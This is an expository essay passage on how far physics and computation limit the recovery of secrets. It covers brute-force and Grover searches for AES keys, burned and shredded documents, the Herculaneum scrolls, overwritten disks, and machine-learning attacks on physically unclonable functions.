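These figures are for trying every key. On average the attacker finds the right one halfway through, but halving the figures makes no practical difference. Fourmilab's *Brute-Forcing a 256 Bit Encryption Key* (2021) repeats a figure of 5.9 × 10²⁰ Suns for one year, which is about twice as high. Riedinger calculates that a conventional computer using all the energy the Sun will radiate in its remaining five billion years or so would have less than three chances in 100 billion of finding a 256-bit key.

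The 128-bit figure understates the energy an attacker on Earth would need. A refrigerator that moves heat from 3 K to a room at 300 K uses about 100 times as much energy as it removes, so cooling the computer gains nothing and the minimum is about 270 TWh. Testing a key also takes far more than one erasure. *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation* (Kotukh, 2026) derives about 2¹⁵ logic gates per AES-128 key from NIST's estimates. If each gate erased one bit, a full search would need about 89,000 TWh even at 3 K, roughly three years of the world's electricity.

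Real hardware uses much more energy than the single-erasure minimum. In a 2021 post to a cryptography mailing list, Goucher estimated that the 89 petawatts of sunlight reaching the Earth's surface could power 10²⁷ Bitcoin hashes per second. That is about 9 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per hash, three trillion times the minimum. If testing a key takes about as much energy, searching all 128-bit keys would use all of that sunlight for nearly 11,000 years. Mining chips have improved since then, but even with a hundredfold improvement, the search would take about a century.

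So a 128-bit key resists exhaustive search because real hardware is inefficient, and an AI that designed far better chips could reduce that protection. A 256-bit key would be safe even from a perfectly efficient machine, as long as the machine erases at least one bit per trial.

### Computing without erasing

That proviso matters because a computer doesn't have to erase anything in order to compute. A NOT gate is reversible because its output determines its input, but an AND gate isn't, since an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. The Toffoli gate makes AND reversible by passing two bits through unchanged and flipping a third if both are 1, so a third bit that starts at 0 ends up holding the AND of the other two. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible steps like this are enough for any computation. A reversible search machine could therefore reject wrong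 keys without erasing anything. It would encrypt a known message under a trial key, compare the result with the ciphertext, run the encryption backwards to clear its workspace, and move on to the next key.

A computer's energy still limits its speed. Under the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a system with average energy *E* needs a time of at least *h*/4*E* to change into a fully distinguishable state, where *h* is Planck's constant. A computer can therefore perform at most 4*E*/*h* operations per second, however it divides its energy among parallel processors. The machine has to contain this energy but doesn't have to use it up. Lloyd applied the limit to an "ultimate laptop", a one-kilogram computer that devotes all the energy in its mass to logic, and got about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

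At one operation per key, the ultimate laptop would finish a 128-bit search in less than a trillionth of a second. A 256-bit search would take it 7 × 10¹⁸ years, but a similar machine with a ten-thousandth of the Moon's mass could finish in one year. The speed limit alone therefore doesn't rule out a 256-bit search. Goucher came to the same conclusion from a related bound due to Hans Bremermann, which does rule out a 512-bit search.

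Nobody knows how to build anything close to Lloyd's laptop, which would need complete control over a kilogram of matter whose energy is normally locked up in its particles. According to *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, gravity lowers Lloyd's limit by three orders of magnitude for parallel computation and nine for serial. The same paper puts the Margolus–Levitin limit for a more realistic computer, which stores its data in atomic nuclei, at about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. One such machine would take 4 × 10²⁹ years to complete a 256-bit search. However, Riedinger cites an argument that energy considerations alone can't limit computation, so these numbers are less secure than Landauer's bound.

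### Grover's algorithm

A quantum computer can search in far fewer steps, using an algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996. The computer's state gives each candidate key an *amplitude*, a number whose square is the probability that a measurement will return that key. With four candidates, every amplitude starts at ½. The computer runs the cipher on all four in superposition and reverses the sign of the amplitude for the key that fits the known ciphertext, which leaves ½, ½, ½ and −½. It then reflects each amplitude about their average, ¼. Each ½ becomes 0 and the −½ becomes 1, so a measurement will certainly return the right key.

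A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm needs about (π/4)√*N* rounds to find the right key among *N*, because each round raises that key's amplitude only slightly. This is roughly 2⁶⁴ rounds for a 128-bit key and 2¹²⁸ for a 256-bit key. Christof Zalka proved in 1997 that no quantum algorithm can do better if all it can do with the cipher is test keys. Unlike the hardness assumptions behind encryption, this limit is a theorem, and it applies to a superintelligence too.

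The rounds have to run one after another, which makes the algorithm hard to speed up. Splitting the 128-bit keys among 65,536 quantum computers reduces the rounds per machine from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁵⁶, not 2⁴⁸, because the number of rounds grows with the square root of the number of keys each machine searches. The total across all machines rises to 2⁷². To finish *S* times sooner, an attacker needs *S*² times as many machines. The attacker also can't save a partial result and resume later, as Sarah D. and Peter C. (2024) point out in *On the practical cost of Grover for AES key recovery*. If a machine loses its quantum state, its run has to start again.

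For AES-128, Valsorda optimistically assumes quantum hardware that performs one error-corrected gate per microsecond for ten years without a fault. Testing a key takes 232 of these gates in sequence. At that rate, a single machine would need about 100 million years to find the key. Finishing in ten years would take 140 trillion quantum circuits running in parallel, each with 724 error-corrected qubits.

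An error-corrected qubit consists of many physical ones, and each step of a quantum search with Grover's algorithm uses far more resources than a classical step. Sarah D. and Peter C. of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre included this overhead in their estimates, assuming that physical operations fail once in 10,000 times and that each cycle of error correction takes 200 nanoseconds. Breaking AES-128 in just under two years would then take about 4 × 10²⁴ physical qubits and 2¹²¹ qubit-cycles. AES-256 would take 2²⁵⁰ qubit-cycles and more qubits than the Sun has atoms. They describe these figures as close to the classical security levels, but the comparison is loose because a classical trial of one AES-128 key takes about 2¹⁵ gates, or 2¹⁴³ for the whole search. Grover's algorithm therefore still needs fewer basic operations. Whether it would be cheaper depends on the price of a qubit-cycle,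 which is currently very high.

Hash functions have a similar overhead. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) cites an estimate that running SHA-256 on an error-corrected quantum computer multiplies the simple count of 2¹²⁸ steps by about 2³⁸.

### How much protection physics gives against quantum search

Better engineering could reduce these overheads, but physicists disagree about how much. Riedinger derives a minimum energy of about √*N* × *ħ*/*t* for a quantum search that takes time *t*, where *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π. This limit would allow a 6.5-kilowatt machine to find a 128-bit key in less than a nanosecond, and a 65-megawatt machine to find a 256-bit key in under a tenth of a second. Riedinger concludes that keys need to be about three times as long, rather than twice, to give the same protection against a quantum attacker as against a classical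 one. In his data-centre example, a 394-bit key replaces a 128-bit key.

Perlner and Liu (2017), in *Thermodynamic Analysis of Classical and Quantum Search Algorithms*, reach a very different result because they don't assume, as Riedinger does, that the computer is perfectly isolated. They set such "ballistic" designs aside, arguing that small errors would ruin a long computation. In their model, thermal noise pushes a reversible computer backwards and forwards at random, so it has to use a little energy on each step to make progress, and more per step the faster it runs. The energy for Grover's algorithm then grows as *N*/*t*, not √*N*/*t*. A classical reversible machine that wanders randomly through the keys has the same scaling, so quantum search has no basic energy advantage in this model, although the classical version needs much more memory at a fixed temperature.

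Their formula and their typical figures for the circuit that tests a key imply that a Grover search for a 256-bit key would take about three million years with the Sun's entire output. A search for a 128-bit key would take a few hours with 65 megawatts. These are order-of-magnitude figures that leave out most of the overhead of error correction, but they support the same conclusion as the classical ones. A 256-bit search would take an extraordinary amount of energy on any machine that has to cope with noise, whereas the security of a 128-bit key depends on how hard the machine is to build.

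Standards bodies base their advice on machines that somebody might plausibly build. Valsorda quotes NIST's view that AES-128 "will remain secure for decades to come" and notes that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security still recommends it for new systems. The US government's CNSA 2.0 rules require 256-bit keys, but he thinks the aim is a uniform security level. This advice looks sound for ordinary secrets. Someone who wants protection from any machine that a superintelligence might eventually build has good reason to choose 256 bits, since the longer key adds very little overhead.

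### What the bounds leave open

All these limits, like Zalka's theorem, assume a search in which a wrong guess reveals only that it was wrong. But an attacker can study how the cipher works instead of just testing keys. NIST made its advice conditional on nobody finding new weaknesses in AES.

A 256-bit key could remain out of reach even if a new method greatly reduced the number of trials. The method would have to cut that number by a factor of about 2⁶⁸ before a year of the Sun's output could supply the energy for one bit erasure per remaining trial at 3 K. Larger reductions have happened, however. Letter frequencies provided one against simple substitution ciphers, and Shor's quantum algorithm would factor a 2,048-bit RSA number without searching through candidates at all.

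*Ultimate Cryptography*, an essay from around 2001, used Lloyd's limit to estimate that 196-bit keys would withstand exhaustive search by any laptop-sized computer. It was much less definite about mathematics. It predicted that well within the next thousand years, most of the problems that now confound mathematicians would seem elementary and people would know whether today's kinds of cipher can be made secure.

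## Burned, shredded and overwritten records

Most secrets that people destroy were never encrypted. People burn letters, shred contracts or overwrite files and expect the contents to be gone. When this works, it is usually because the information has spread beyond anything an observer could measure. Computational hardness has little to do with it, and extra intelligence helps mainly in finding something else to measure.

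### Reversible laws and finite measurements

The laws of motion never merge two different states into one. This rule, which underlies Landauer's bound, also applies to fire, and most physicists think it applies even to black holes. Two letters that differ by a single word therefore burn into different arrangements of ash, smoke, gas and heat. Someone who knew the exact final state of every particle could in principle run the laws backwards and read the letter. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it, and could therefore be certain of both the future and the past.

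Observers can make only a finite number of measurements, each with limited precision, so information can persist in the universe and still be missing from every set of measurements that anyone could make. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) used this gap to argue that some tasks have a "low ceiling", meaning that even a superintelligence could not do them well. They defined a superintelligence as something with arbitrarily large computing power that is still bound by physical law. Their main concern was forecasting, but most of their argument also applies to inferring the past, as in recovering the text of a burned letter.

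### Twelve bounces of a pinball

A system is *chaotic* if small errors in what an observer knows about it grow exponentially. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* works through an example with three disks on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has a radius of *R* = 2 cm, and the gaps between disks are *L* = 5 cm. A ball bounces between the disks without losing speed.

Suppose the ball could be on either of two parallel paths, a tiny distance *d* apart. Because the disk is curved, the paths meet its surface at angles that differ by at least *d*/*R*, and reflection doubles the difference. After crossing the gap to the next disk, the paths are at least 2*Ld*/*R* apart, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2*L*/*R*, which is 5.

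An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, over 12 bounces. The error is then 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk, so the ball might hit the next disk squarely or miss it altogether.

Better instruments don't help much, because predicting each further bounce takes five times the precision. AI Impacts treats the width of an atom as the limit in principle, but that is too strict for an object as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, the uncertainty principle allows an error as small as about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, more than ten million times smaller than an atom. That precision would increase the number of predictable bounces only from 12 to about 22.

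The idealised table obeys the same rules in reverse. An observer who measures the ball's position to within an atom's width can trace its path back through about 12 bounces, but can't work out how it was moving before then. The calculation needs only school geometry, but going further back would take a more precise measurement. No amount of computing can supply the missing digits, so in this respect chaos is more like the one-time pad than AES.

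### Heat, mixing and escaping light

Errors grow much faster in a gas. An air molecule travels about 70 nanometres between collisions and behaves roughly like a sphere 0.4 nanometres across, so by the same formula each collision multiplies an error by about 350. An error of a billionth of a molecule's width grows larger than the molecule after four collisions, in less than a nanosecond.

When a page burns, molecules from its inked and blank parts mix with each other and with the air in the room. To run the fire backwards, an observer would need the exact state of the air as well, and nobody recorded the positions of its molecules beforehand. She would also need the state of the walls, because they exchange heat with the air. Heninger and Johnson count thermal noise and outside forces among the uncertainties that chaos amplifies, since no system is fully isolated.

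The statistics of chaotic motion are often predictable even when the details are not. An investigator may be able to tell from the soot how hot a fire was and perhaps what kind of paper burned. But these averages would be almost the same whatever text the burned letter contained.

Some of the information leaves as light. A sheet of office paper weighs about five grams and releases about 80,000 joules when it burns. Part of that energy is emitted as infrared radiation, in more than 10²³ photons. Most of them strike the walls and warm them slightly, but some escape through the window into the sky. Nothing travels faster than light, so nobody who starts searching after the fire can catch up with the ones that escaped. This applies even to a superintelligence, unless it had a detector in place beforehand.

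Reversing the fire exactly would take all of those photons, but reading the letter may not, because it only requires some surviving feature that depends on the words. If the charred sheet is still whole, the ink may reflect infrared light differently from the paper, in which case a suitable camera will show the text. Crushing and stirring the ash prevents this.

### Why running a process backwards magnifies errors

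Fires are also *dissipative*, which means they wear away differences and scatter energy into their surroundings. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl eventually comes to rest at the bottom, and the record of where it started is then in the faint warmth of the bowl and the air. Equations that describe only the marble shrink every difference over time, so running them backwards enlarges every difference, including measurement errors. A tiny error in the marble's final position can move its calculated starting point right across the bowl.

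Ink spreading in water shows how severe this can be. Suppose someone prints dye stripes in still water, one per millimetre. After time *t*, diffusion has reduced the contrast between stripes and gaps by the factor exp(−4π²*Dt*/λ²), where λ is the spacing and *D* describes how fast the dye spreads. For small dye molecules, *D* is around 10⁻⁹ square metres per second. The contrast then falls to about a third of its previous value every 25 seconds, and after ten minutes it is 20 billion times weaker than at the start.

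A program that restores the stripes has to multiply the remaining pattern by 20 billion, which multiplies the errors too. A cubic millimetre of a fairly strong dye solution contains about 6 × 10¹⁴ dye molecules, and their random motion makes that number fluctuate by about one part in 25 million. These fluctuations are hundreds of times larger than what is left of the stripes, so even if an instrument counted every dye molecule, the program would mostly amplify noise. An AI model trained on many pictures of stripes could still produce a sharp picture, but the detail would come from its training data and not from the water.

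### Reassembling shredded paper

Shredding does much less damage than fire because it leaves the ink on the paper and destroys only the arrangement of the pieces. The US defence research agency DARPA tested how much protection shredding gives in its 2011 Shredder Challenge. According to DARPA (2013), the organisers shredded five handwritten documents into more than 10,000 pieces, posted images of the pieces online, and offered $50,000 for a full solution by any method. Teams had to answer questions about what the documents said, as an intelligence analyst would. The puzzles became progressively harder, and Federal News Network reported that the last one alone had more than 6,000 pieces.

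According to DARPA (2011), many experts had doubted that anyone could produce a solution. A small team from San Francisco completed all five puzzles 36 days after the announcement, with nearly 600 hours of work. Its software compared the images and suggested which pieces might belong together, and people checked the suggestions. There were 8,981 registrations, but DARPA counted only 125 teams that solved puzzles correctly and 41 that solved more than two. Communications of the ACM counted only 69 teams with at least one correct answer. The contestants' task was also easier than a real investigation, in which someone would first have to collect and scan the shreds.

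People reconstructed DARPA's shredded documents even though assembling a jigsaw puzzle is NP-complete in general, as Erik and Martin Demaine proved in 2007. The number of possible arrangements didn't prevent this either, although 6,000 pieces can be put in order in about 10²⁰⁰⁶⁵ ways, compared with only 10⁷⁷ possible 256-bit keys.

Shredded handwriting is much easier to reassemble than the hardest jigsaws, in which many pieces fit together equally well and a mistake may not show until the puzzle is nearly finished. A pen stroke that crosses a cut has to continue on the neighbouring piece at the same height and slope and in the same colour. A computer can quickly score all of the roughly 18 million pairs among 6,000 pieces, and each correct match makes the remaining ones easier to find. Searching for an AES key allows no such partial progress, because a key with one wrong bit produces output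 that looks just as random as a key with 60 wrong bits.

So a theorem about the worst case doesn't guarantee that any particular bag of shreds will be hard to reassemble. That would require the average-case hardness that cryptographers ask of a cipher, which ordinary shredding doesn't provide. The San Francisco team left it to people to judge whether two pieces looked right together, but a capable vision system could probably do this faster and more cheaply.

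Finer shredding does help, though for a different reason. Once the pieces are narrower than a pen stroke, most are entirely blank or entirely covered in ink, and a huge number of arrangements fit equally well. As with the torn till receipt, the pieces no longer determine the text, so better algorithms can't recover it.

### Reading the Herculaneum scrolls

When Vesuvius erupted in AD 79, it buried a library in the Roman town of Herculaneum. The heat turned the papyrus scrolls to carbon without burning them away, and left them so fragile that scholars often destroyed them when trying to unroll them. Scanning is also difficult because most of the ink is carbon too, so it barely shows up against the charred papyrus in X-rays.

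One of these scrolls, PHerc. 1667, received a readability score of zero when scholars opened part of it in the 1980s, according to a papyrologist quoted in *Papyrus scroll burnt to a crisp during Vesuvius eruption deciphered* (Kolirin, 2026). In June 2026, *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus* (Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) presented a reading of everything left of it. The researchers scanned the roll without opening it, using a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays, and obtained a three-dimensional image with a resolution of 2.4 micrometres. A neural network picked out the papyrus surface in the image. Software traced that surface as a mesh, people corrected the mesh where it had strayed onto the wrong layer, and the software flattened it into a sheet. A second network then marked where ink was likely.

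Nine papyrologists transcribed and checked the result. They found the lower parts of 22 columns of Greek, with up to 12 lines each, on about 860 square centimetres of writing surface. The text appears to be a Stoic work on ethics. On 33 square centimetres of that surface, the ink is visible but nobody can decipher it confidently.

A language model trained on enough Greek philosophy could write a convincing Stoic treatise even if the scan showed no ink. Angelotti and colleagues reduced the risk of invented text by training their ink-detection network to classify only microscopic regions, without using letters or words as examples. The first examples came from infrared photographs of scroll fragments that earlier scholars had opened, matched to X-ray scans of the same fragments. For later rounds, people selected marks they could identify as ink in the closed scrolls, with help from the output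 of earlier versions of the network. The network could still misclassify a speck as ink, but it had not been trained on Greek and so could not use the language to complete a word.

A second scroll provided a check on this kind of inference. In 2023, entrants in the Vesuvius Challenge, a public competition, used machine learning to read several columns of PHerc. Paris. 4 from a scan with a resolution of 7.9 micrometres. A new scan at 2.4 micrometres makes the ink visible to the human eye as bright deposits on the papyrus. According to Vesuvius Challenge's *An entire Herculaneum scroll has been read for the first time* (2026), these deposits match the 2023 text one-to-one, which confirms that the reading from the coarser scan was correct.

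Much of the text in the scrolls could still be measured even though they had looked destroyed, but other parts are lost. Attempts to open PHerc. 1667 in the nineteenth century, in 1969 and in the 1980s destroyed its outer layers and left about 8 cm of an original height of 19 to 24 cm. Where the papyrus is missing, the papyrologists put their restorations in square brackets to mark them as conjecture. Angelotti and colleagues warn that their method won't work on every sealed roll. The software can jump from one layer to the next in tightly compressed regions, and the strength of the ink signal varies with the ink's recipe and the damage.

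### Recovering overwritten data

A magnetic disk stores each bit as a direction of magnetisation, and writing a new bit leaves a trace of the old one. Crawford (2021) describes a 1987 master's thesis by Venugopal Veeravalli, who connected a spectrum analyser to a magnetic read head and partly reconstructed the contents of an erased disk.

The best-known warning that overwritten data could be recovered is Gutmann's 1996 paper, *Secure Deletion of Data from Magnetic and Solid-State Memory*. He explained that if an ordinary 1 has a signal strength of one, a 1 written over a 0 comes out closer to 0.95, and a 1 written over another 1 closer to 1.05. The drive reads both as 1, but a more sensitive instrument could measure the difference and reveal the earlier bit. Gutmann proposed 35 overwriting passes to prevent this.

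Many people adopted the 35 passes as a rule for every disk. Somebody on a security mailing list cited Gutmann's paper as proof of a real threat, and Altheide (2004), in *New Data Wipe Tools*, directed him to an epilogue that Gutmann had since added. Gutmann complained there that people had turned the scheme into a ritual. The 35 passes combined patterns for many kinds of drive, and no single drive needed all of them.

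Craig Wright, Dave Kleiman and Shyaam Sundhar tested whether overwritten data could be recovered with a magnetic force microscope, which maps a magnetic field by moving a very fine tip across the surface. They presented their paper in December 2008, according to Forensics Wiki's *Recovering Overwritten Data*. On an older drive in pristine condition, they could identify an overwritten bit correctly about 92 percent of the time. On a drive that had been in normal use, they were right about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. At that rate, the chance of getting all eight bits of a byte right is 0.56⁸, or just under one percent.

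That last figure makes recovery look harder than it would be for a very capable attacker, who can use her knowledge of the language to correct errors. Her success depends on how much information the measurements contain. If the errors are independent, a bit read with 56 percent accuracy provides about 0.01 bits of information, and a letter stored as eight bits provides about 0.08. Even a reader who is very good at predicting the next letter of English prose has roughly one bit of uncertainty per letter. The measurements from the used drive therefore contain too little information to determine the text, and no AI could read ordinary prose from them. At 92 percent accuracy, each letter provides nearly five bits, and an attacker could read the text even though about half the bytes contained an error.

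An attacker who already has a copy of a one-megabyte file might still be able to tell whether the used drive once held it, which is easier than recovering an unknown file. If she could take a measurement for every bit of the file, and the 56 percent reflects a real remnant of the old data, she would have around 80,000 bits of evidence, far more than she needs.

Measuring a whole file would be very laborious, however. Forensics Wiki notes that drives vary so much that a technique that works on one may fail on another. Official advice has moved away from repeated overwriting. Blancco, which sells erasure software, reads NIST's revised 2025 guidance as saying that some media don't need multiple passes. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), as the guidance is titled, sets the aim of making access to the data infeasible for a given level of effort. This is a sensible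 test for a disk that may still contain stray copies, since more effort will find more of them, but no amount of effort will recover a bit whose earlier value has left no measurable effect.

### Surviving copies

Stray copies of deleted data are common. Garfinkel and Malan tested tools that try to overwrite everything the user has deleted by filling the disk with one enormous file. The method overwrote deleted data on the main Windows and Mac file systems but not on three file systems used with Linux. In one case, as much as 60 megabytes of a 488-megabyte device remained untouched. The names of deleted files often survived as well. Solid-state drives can also retain old data for some time after the user has apparently replaced it, because they spread out wear by writing new data to fresh cells.

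Other copies are beyond the owner's control. The recipient of an email has a copy, and both mail providers and their backup systems may have one too. A photograph of a handwritten note may have synchronised to a second device unnoticed. If a document exists in five places and each copy independently has a 90 percent chance of being destroyed, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one survives. With 20 copies, the chance is 88 percent.

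*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits prediction but denies that this would stop a superintelligence from outsmarting people. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* suggests that a capable system would choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. By the same reasoning, an attacker who wanted the contents of a burned letter would look for the words somewhere other than in the smoke.

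Even if a letter has been completely burned, an investigator may be able to learn its secret from other records, without a full copy. A reply may quote the letter, and a train ticket or a bank payment may show what the writer did next. Each record rules out some possible contents, and an AI that can search millions of documents is well suited to combining these records.

The Herculaneum texts are unusual in having no such backup. Angelotti and colleagues note that much of the rest of classical literature survives because medieval scribes copied it, but every work identified in the library so far is unknown from any other source. From a third sealed scroll, PHerc. 139, they recovered the title of Book 8 of *On Gods* by the Epicurean philosopher Philodemus. Scholars had previously identified only Book 1 for certain under that title. Someone who had read every other surviving ancient text could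 not have supplied the words of Book 8.

A random 128-bit key has even less connection with the rest of the world, since nothing about its owner's life or opinions makes one value more likely than another. If she writes it on a slip of paper, keeps no other copy, burns the slip and stirs the ash, nobody can recover the key from the ash. But any file she encrypted with the key is also a trace of it, and only that trace is protected by computational hardness.

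## Physical systems claimed to be hard to invert

Cryptographers design ciphers to be hard to reverse, but some researchers have proposed that physical objects can be hard to reverse without such design. If so, some traces might be as hard to decode as an AES ciphertext even though nobody encrypted anything. Researchers have studied this idea most closely in cheap identification tokens, whose behaviour depends on accidental variations in manufacturing, and in black holes, whose radiation should in principle reveal what fell in.

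### Glass beads in epoxy

In 2002 Ravikanth Pappu and colleagues at MIT described a "physical one-way function". It was a block of clear epoxy, one centimetre square and 2.5 millimetres thick, that contained tiny glass spheres and cost about a cent in materials. Laser light passing through the block bounces off many spheres, and the scattered waves interfere to form a speckle pattern of bright and dark spots. A camera records the pattern and a program reduces it to 2,400 bits. According to MIT News, the positions of the spheres contain about a trillion bits of data.

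The pattern is very sensitive to how the block and beam are aligned. Turning the block by a tenth of a degree or moving the beam by 60 micrometres produced an unrelated set of bits. Repeated readings at the same settings differed in about a quarter of their bits, because the block never returned to quite the same position. The team therefore accepted a token if no more than 41 percent of the bits had changed.

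A bank could use such a token as a key card. Before issuing it, the bank would record the responses to a few hundred secret laser settings. When the customer put the card into a terminal, the bank would send one of those settings, compare the response with its record, and never use that setting again. An eavesdropper would learn only settings that were no longer useful.

To cheat the bank, a thief only has to predict the response to a new setting, not work out where the spheres are. A single response gives her little information, since the team estimated that it contains about 233 independent bits. But roughly four billion responses would be enough to carry a trillion bits, and the team counted about 24 billion usable settings, so the responses can't all be independent. A thief who had collected enough of them could in principle infer the rest. Any further protection would have to come from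 the difficulty of the computation.

Pappu's team estimated that simulating one response would take about 10²⁶ operations, even with a complete map of the spheres, and considered this infeasible. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second, as the largest scientific machines now do, would take about three years. In the terms used for ciphers, that is about 86 bits of security per response.

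Much easier methods may also exist. Light waves add, so when two beams enter the block together, the light that emerges is the sum of what each would produce alone. A large table of fixed numbers can therefore describe the block's effect on incoming light. A thief who had the token for a while could try to estimate that table from measurements, without locating the spheres, although a camera records only brightness, which makes this harder. The team knew that the response was linear in this sense, and suggested that a nonlinear material would allow far more settings. They also acknowledged that their scheme relied on technological limits with no theoretical basis, instead of on unproved conjectures about numbers.

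### A race between two signals

A *physically unclonable function*, or PUF, is a device that takes an input, called a challenge, and returns an output, called a response, that depends on random variations from manufacturing. Engineers soon built electronic versions, which need no laser. *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues, 2010) lists three requirements for a "strong" PUF, the kind to which outsiders can freely send challenges. First, nobody, including the manufacturer, should be able to build a copy. Second, nobody should be able to read out all the challenge–response pairs within days or weeks. The third requirement, the only one that resembles a hardness assumption, is that nobody should be able to predict the response to a random new challenge, even after seeing many other pairs.

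The best-known design is the *arbiter chip*. Two electrical signals start together and race through a row of stages, each controlled by one bit of the challenge. The signals swap tracks if the bit is 1 and stay on their own tracks if it is 0. At the end, a small circuit called the arbiter outputs a 0 or a 1, depending on which signal arrives first. The wires in different chips differ slightly, so the same challenge can produce different outputs on different chips. A chip with 64 stages has 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible challenges. Reading the responses to all of them at a million per second would take nearly 600,000 years.

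A short calculation shows how little this protects. Let *Dᵢ* be the time by which the upper signal trails the lower one after stage *i*. If the tracks stay straight, the stage adds some fixed amount *aᵢ* to the gap. If they cross, the signals change places, which reverses the sign of the gap, and the stage adds a different amount *bᵢ*. Write *cᵢ* = 1 for a straight stage and *cᵢ* = −1 for a crossed one. One formula then covers both cases:

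*Dᵢ* = *cᵢ*(*Dᵢ₋₁* + *dᵢ*) + *mᵢ*, where *dᵢ* = (*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*)/2 and *mᵢ* = (*aᵢ* + *bᵢ*)/2.

Applying the formula stage by stage multiplies each delay by the signs of the stages that follow. Let *xᵢ* be the product of all the signs from *cᵢ* to the last one, *cₖ*, and let *xₖ₊₁* = 1. The final gap is then

*Dₖ* = *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂* + … + *wₖ₊₁xₖ₊₁*,

where *w₁* = *d₁*, *wₖ₊₁* = *mₖ*, and every weight in between is *wᵢ* = *dᵢ* + *mᵢ₋₁*.

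For example, suppose that a three-stage chip has these delays, in picoseconds:

| Stage | Added if straight | Added if crossed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | −4 |

The four weights are 1, −1, 5 and −1. If the challenge is straight, crossed, straight, the gap is 3 after the first stage, −3 + 5 = 2 after the second and 2 + 2 = 4 after the third, so the lower signal wins. The values of *x* for this challenge are −1, −1, 1 and 1, and the weighted sum −1 + 1 + 5 − 1 is also 4.

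An attacker who knows the design can compute every *x* from the challenge, and the weights depend only on the chip. So although a 64-stage chip accepts 1.8 × 10¹⁹ different challenges, 65 unknown weights determine all its responses.

### Learning the chip from its answers

Each challenge can be treated as a point whose coordinates are the 65 values of *x*. The weights define a flat boundary through this space, and the chip outputs 1 for points on one side and 0 for points on the other. To predict the chip's output, an attacker has to find the boundary, which is one of the oldest problems in machine learning.

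Rührmair and colleagues used logistic regression. The program starts with arbitrary weights and computes the weighted sum *s* for each challenge with a recorded response. It converts *s* into a probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) that the response is 1. It then adjusts every weight slightly to make the recorded responses more probable, and repeats this until its predictions stop improving. For a single arbiter chip, the problem has no false solutions where the program could get stuck.

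Converting the challenge bits to values of *x* makes the chip much easier to model. As a function of the raw bits, the chip's behavior looks erratic because flipping the last bit reverses the effect of every earlier stage. Anyone who knows how the chip works can remove this apparent complexity with a line of code.

As a rule of thumb, the number of challenge-response pairs needed to fit a flat boundary is about the number of weights divided by the error rate the attacker will accept. For 65 weights and a one percent error rate, that is about 6,500 pairs. A chip that answers a million challenges per second would supply them in less than a hundredth of a second. Rührmair and colleagues found that the number of pairs they needed grew only in proportion to the size of the design, or slightly faster. They used a consumer PC worth less than €1,000 and a cluster worth about €30,000.

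At the sizes they attacked, their models predicted the responses more reliably than real chips repeat their own responses. A checker that tolerates a chip's normal noise would therefore also accept the model. Most of these results came from simulated chips, but Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues, in *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data*, later used more than four million pairs from real chips and found that the attacks worked almost as well. They added that a fraudster could build the models into a fake smartcard with relatively few logic gates.

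### Combining several chips

Designers tried to stop these attacks by giving the same challenge to several arbiter chips and publishing only the XOR of their outputs, which is whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Rührmair and colleagues compare eight 256-stage chips combined this way with a single 2,048-stage chip. Both designs contain about the same amount of randomness, but the combined chips are much harder to model.

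The combined chips are harder to model because their response depends on the product of eight weighted sums with 257 terms each, whereas a single chip requires fitting only one sum with 2,049 terms. Multiplying out the product would give a single weighted sum, but with up to 1.9 × 10¹⁹ terms. The attacker can avoid this by fitting the eight sums directly, but the program can then get stuck on false solutions and have to start again. In the experiments, the number of pairs needed grew slowly with the number of chips, while the training time grew faster than any polynomial. The pairs therefore determine the secret even when computing it from them is infeasible, as with a ciphertext and its key.

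However, each extra chip makes the combined output less reliable for the honest user. If noise flips each chip's output three percent of the time, it flips the combined output of eight chips about 20 percent of the time, and that of 16 chips about 31 percent of the time. Designers can reduce the errors by running every race many times and taking a majority vote, which in principle lets them combine more chips.

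The noise is also a trace. An attacker can submit the same challenge repeatedly and record whether the response changes. If it does, at least one of the races was nearly a tie. She can then search for a set of weights that predicts near ties for the challenges with unstable responses, which lets her model one chip at a time instead of all of them together. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (Fei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers have used reliability data in this way against large XOR designs that had seemed resistant.

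### Newer designs and newer attacks

Later designs have also been broken. Researchers proposed the Interpose PUF in 2018, and others broke it in 2020. The heterogeneous feed-forward PUF, in which the result partway through a race sets some of the later challenge bits, was proposed in 2020 and broken in 2024. Fei and colleagues note that broken designs have often passed standard tests of randomness. These tests detect simple statistical patterns, but an attacker can use any pattern, including one that appears only after a change of coordinates.

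A more recent design, the Configurable Tristate PUF, switches between several kinds of circuit depending on the challenge. Fei and colleagues call it currently "secure", and the quotation marks are theirs. Attackers have to tailor each attack to the structure of its target, so a new design can look strong because nobody has yet built the right attack. An AI system that could do this tailoring would probably break new designs sooner than the two to four years that earlier ones lasted.

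Fei and colleagues estimate how well an ideal predictor could do, so their result doesn't depend on particular attacks or change when learning algorithms improve. Their program calculates how strongly all the chips consistent with the observed pairs agree about the next response. This helps decide how many pairs a chip can safely reveal. But it measures the information an attacker is missing, which shrinks as the attacker collects more pairs. Once the pairs determine the chip's behaviour, only computational hardness could protect it, and the estimate can't show that it does.

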